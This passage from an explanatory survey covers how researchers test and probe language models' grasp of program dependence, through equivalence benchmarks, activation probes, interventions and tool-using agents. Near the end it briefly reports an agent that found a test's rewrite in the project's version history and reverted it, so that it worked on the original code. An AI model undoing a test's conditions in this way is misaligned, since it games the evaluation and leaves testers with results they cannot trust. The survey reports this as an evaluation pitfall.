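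A harder task is to judge whether two programs always behave alike. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Program analysis supplied the labels for 400 of the pairs. A generator wrote random C programs, and a tool based on the LLVM compiler identified their dead code. Removing dead code gave an equivalent program, and removing live code gave a different one. In the running example with `s = i` added, deleting line 7 would give an equivalent pair and deleting line 8 would not.

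The models averaged 47.9% on the dead-code pairs, slightly worse than guessing, and 76.4% on pairs with only renamed variables. Length probably explains part of the gap, since the dead-code programs averaged 541 lines and the renamed ones 70. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 38.5% on the dead-code pairs. Random guessing would rarely score below 45% on 400 questions, so some feature of the programs must have biased the model towards wrong answers.

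The models also tended to judge that programs that looked different gave different results. Some pairs contained code for graphics processors that a compiler had restructured without changing its results. o3-mini, the best model overall, recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs of this kind, but 90.5% of the pairs whose results differed. For o1-mini the figures were 2.5% and 99.0%.

o3-mini did recognise one restructured program as equivalent to its original. The developers then deleted either of two synchronisation lines that the new version needed, and o3-mini still answered "equivalent" both times. Its correct first answer would have counted as understanding if nobody had asked about the altered versions.

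### Dependence labels for a model's internal states

The same graphs can help researchers study what happens inside a model. As a language model processes a program, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations for two statements whether the graph has a data dependence edge between them. The language model itself does not change. If the probe does well on new programs, the activations probably contain information about data dependence.

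Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, probed seven models in this way, using graphs from Joern as labels. Their measure is 100% for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. On the four smaller models, they found:

- CodeBERT exceeded 60% on both control and data dependence, although its training did not use data flow.
- GraphCodeBERT, a related model from 2021 that also receives data-flow information during training, was better at judging whether two statements belonged to the same dependence graph, at least in Java.
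- CodeT5 was the best at direct dependences, so training on data flow did not give GraphCodeBERT a general advantage.

All seven models did better on control dependence than on the edges of the control flow graph. This is odd, because tools compute control dependence from that graph. The probe may have relied on an easier cue, such as nesting.

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. As a check, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, the researcher cannot tell whether a high score reflects the activations or the probe. This check matters for Ma and colleagues' results because their probe was a small neural network with a trainable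 layer for combining tokens.

A control with random labels does not rule out every cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter control for cases where the right label partly depends on position. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that has learned only position cannot beat it. For dependences, a researcher could shuffle labels only among pairs of statements with the same distance between them and the same difference in indentation. A probe that still beat this control would be using more than distance and indentation.

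In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler probe, just a weighted sum of the activations. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a directed graph in which no chain of edges returns to its start. Their probes predicted how deep a step lies in such a graph, how far apart two steps are, and whether one depends directly on the other. Most of the experiments used logic puzzles whose proofs supplied the graph.

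In Qwen3-14B, the predictions were best in the middle layers, around layer 25. Zhong and colleagues compared them with those of probes that saw a statement without the rest of the puzzle, probes that saw only word counts, and probes trained on shuffled labels. All three did much worse, and shuffled labels left almost no signal.

They also built graphs from Python solutions to 260 programming problems. Their software links each statement to the latest lines that set its variables and to the conditions around it. It also copies in the body of each function the program calls. As models wrote their own solutions, the probes recovered more of the graph, and this increase tended to come before the increase in correct answers. The pattern was noisier than on the logic puzzles.

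These graphs leave out part of what a PDG contains. In the running program, line 5 reads the `i` that line 9 sets, and line 9 runs only if the condition on line 5 is true. An acyclic graph has to drop one of those edges. It also cannot record that lines 7, 8 and 9 each depend on themselves. The software also links a statement with no other source to earlier statements, so even `s = 0` could get a source. The probe's success on code is therefore weak evidence that a model represents loops.

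### What an intervention adds

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the rest of the model may not use it. For example, the activations might encode that line 10 reads the value of `s` set on line 7, while the model bases its answer on the distance between the lines.

In an intervention, a researcher changes the model's activations and checks whether its answer changes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a program prints the sum 6 for an input of 4. If line 2 were `s = 1`, the sum would be 7. The researcher can run the model on both versions of the program, then repeat the original run with the activations at line 7 copied from the run on the altered version. If the answer becomes 7, the model was carrying the value of `s` through line 7, as the dependence trace 2, 7, 10 requires. Copying the activations at line 8, which is not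 in the trace, should have no effect.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used this method on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained it from scratch on 450,000 programs. Each program had sixteen assignments, such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and ended with a query for the value of one variable. Finding the answer took one to four steps.

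The model first learned to give the number on line 1 or line 2. Long chains tend to start near the top, so this raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%. Later its accuracy jumped to more than 99.9%. To see how the final model worked, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered run. In most programs, the new number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9.

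However, when the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more steps, the model moved the number straight to the end of the program in the first layers. It was still using the old shortcut in these cases, despite its nearly perfect score. Accuracy could not have revealed this, because the shortcut gave the right answer.

Wu and colleagues also used probes to find which parts of the activations held numbers and which held variable names. Swapping only those parts changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. Using both methods gives stronger evidence than using either alone, because the probe locates the information and the swap shows that the model uses it. But the programs had no branches or loops, and the model had learned no other task. The study therefore shows that a transformer can follow chains of data dependences, but not whether a general model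 does so on ordinary code.

Zhong and colleagues intervened on a general model, Qwen3-4B, but only on logic puzzles. They took 121 puzzles that the model had got wrong and nudged its activations towards the correct proof graph while it reasoned. Over three attempts at each puzzle, correct answers rose from 47 out of 363 to 63 with one nudge and to 73 with three. The total barely changed on puzzles that the model had originally got right. The main comparison is with no nudge, so a random nudge of the same size might also have helped. The nudge also came from the correct proof, so it may have carried information about the answer itself.

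### When the model can run code

A model that can run code can answer without tracing dependences itself, by calling a slicer or writing a short program that solves the equations for reaching definitions. Its score then measures whether it chooses a suitable tool, follows the question's conventions and reads the output correctly, which may be more useful in practice than tracing dependences. Testers should report results with and without tools separately and record which commands the model ran.

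A model can also draw wrong conclusions from tool results. For example, if it runs the program only on an input of 1, it might conclude that line 7 cannot affect the sum. Questions about such cases test whether a model draws only conclusions that its runs support.

Some evidence suggests that surface form still matters when models have tools, though it comes from fixing bugs, not from dependence questions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two agent frameworks, which let a model search, edit and run a project's code. The study used 54 tasks from two benchmarks, giving 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 versions rewritten to behave the same.

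The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the fall was statistically significant in six. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Even when the agents succeeded, they used up to 23% more tokens, measured by cost, on the rewritten code.

Some failures came from matching names. The rewriting had added unused strings that repeated words from the bug report, and in one task these misled Opus 4.5 when it searched the project for a keyword. A dependence analysis would have shown that nothing reads those strings.

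Other agents noticed that the code looked strange, and one found the rewrite in the project's version history and undid it. Testers who give a model tools should therefore supply the changed program without its history, or the model may answer a question about the original program.
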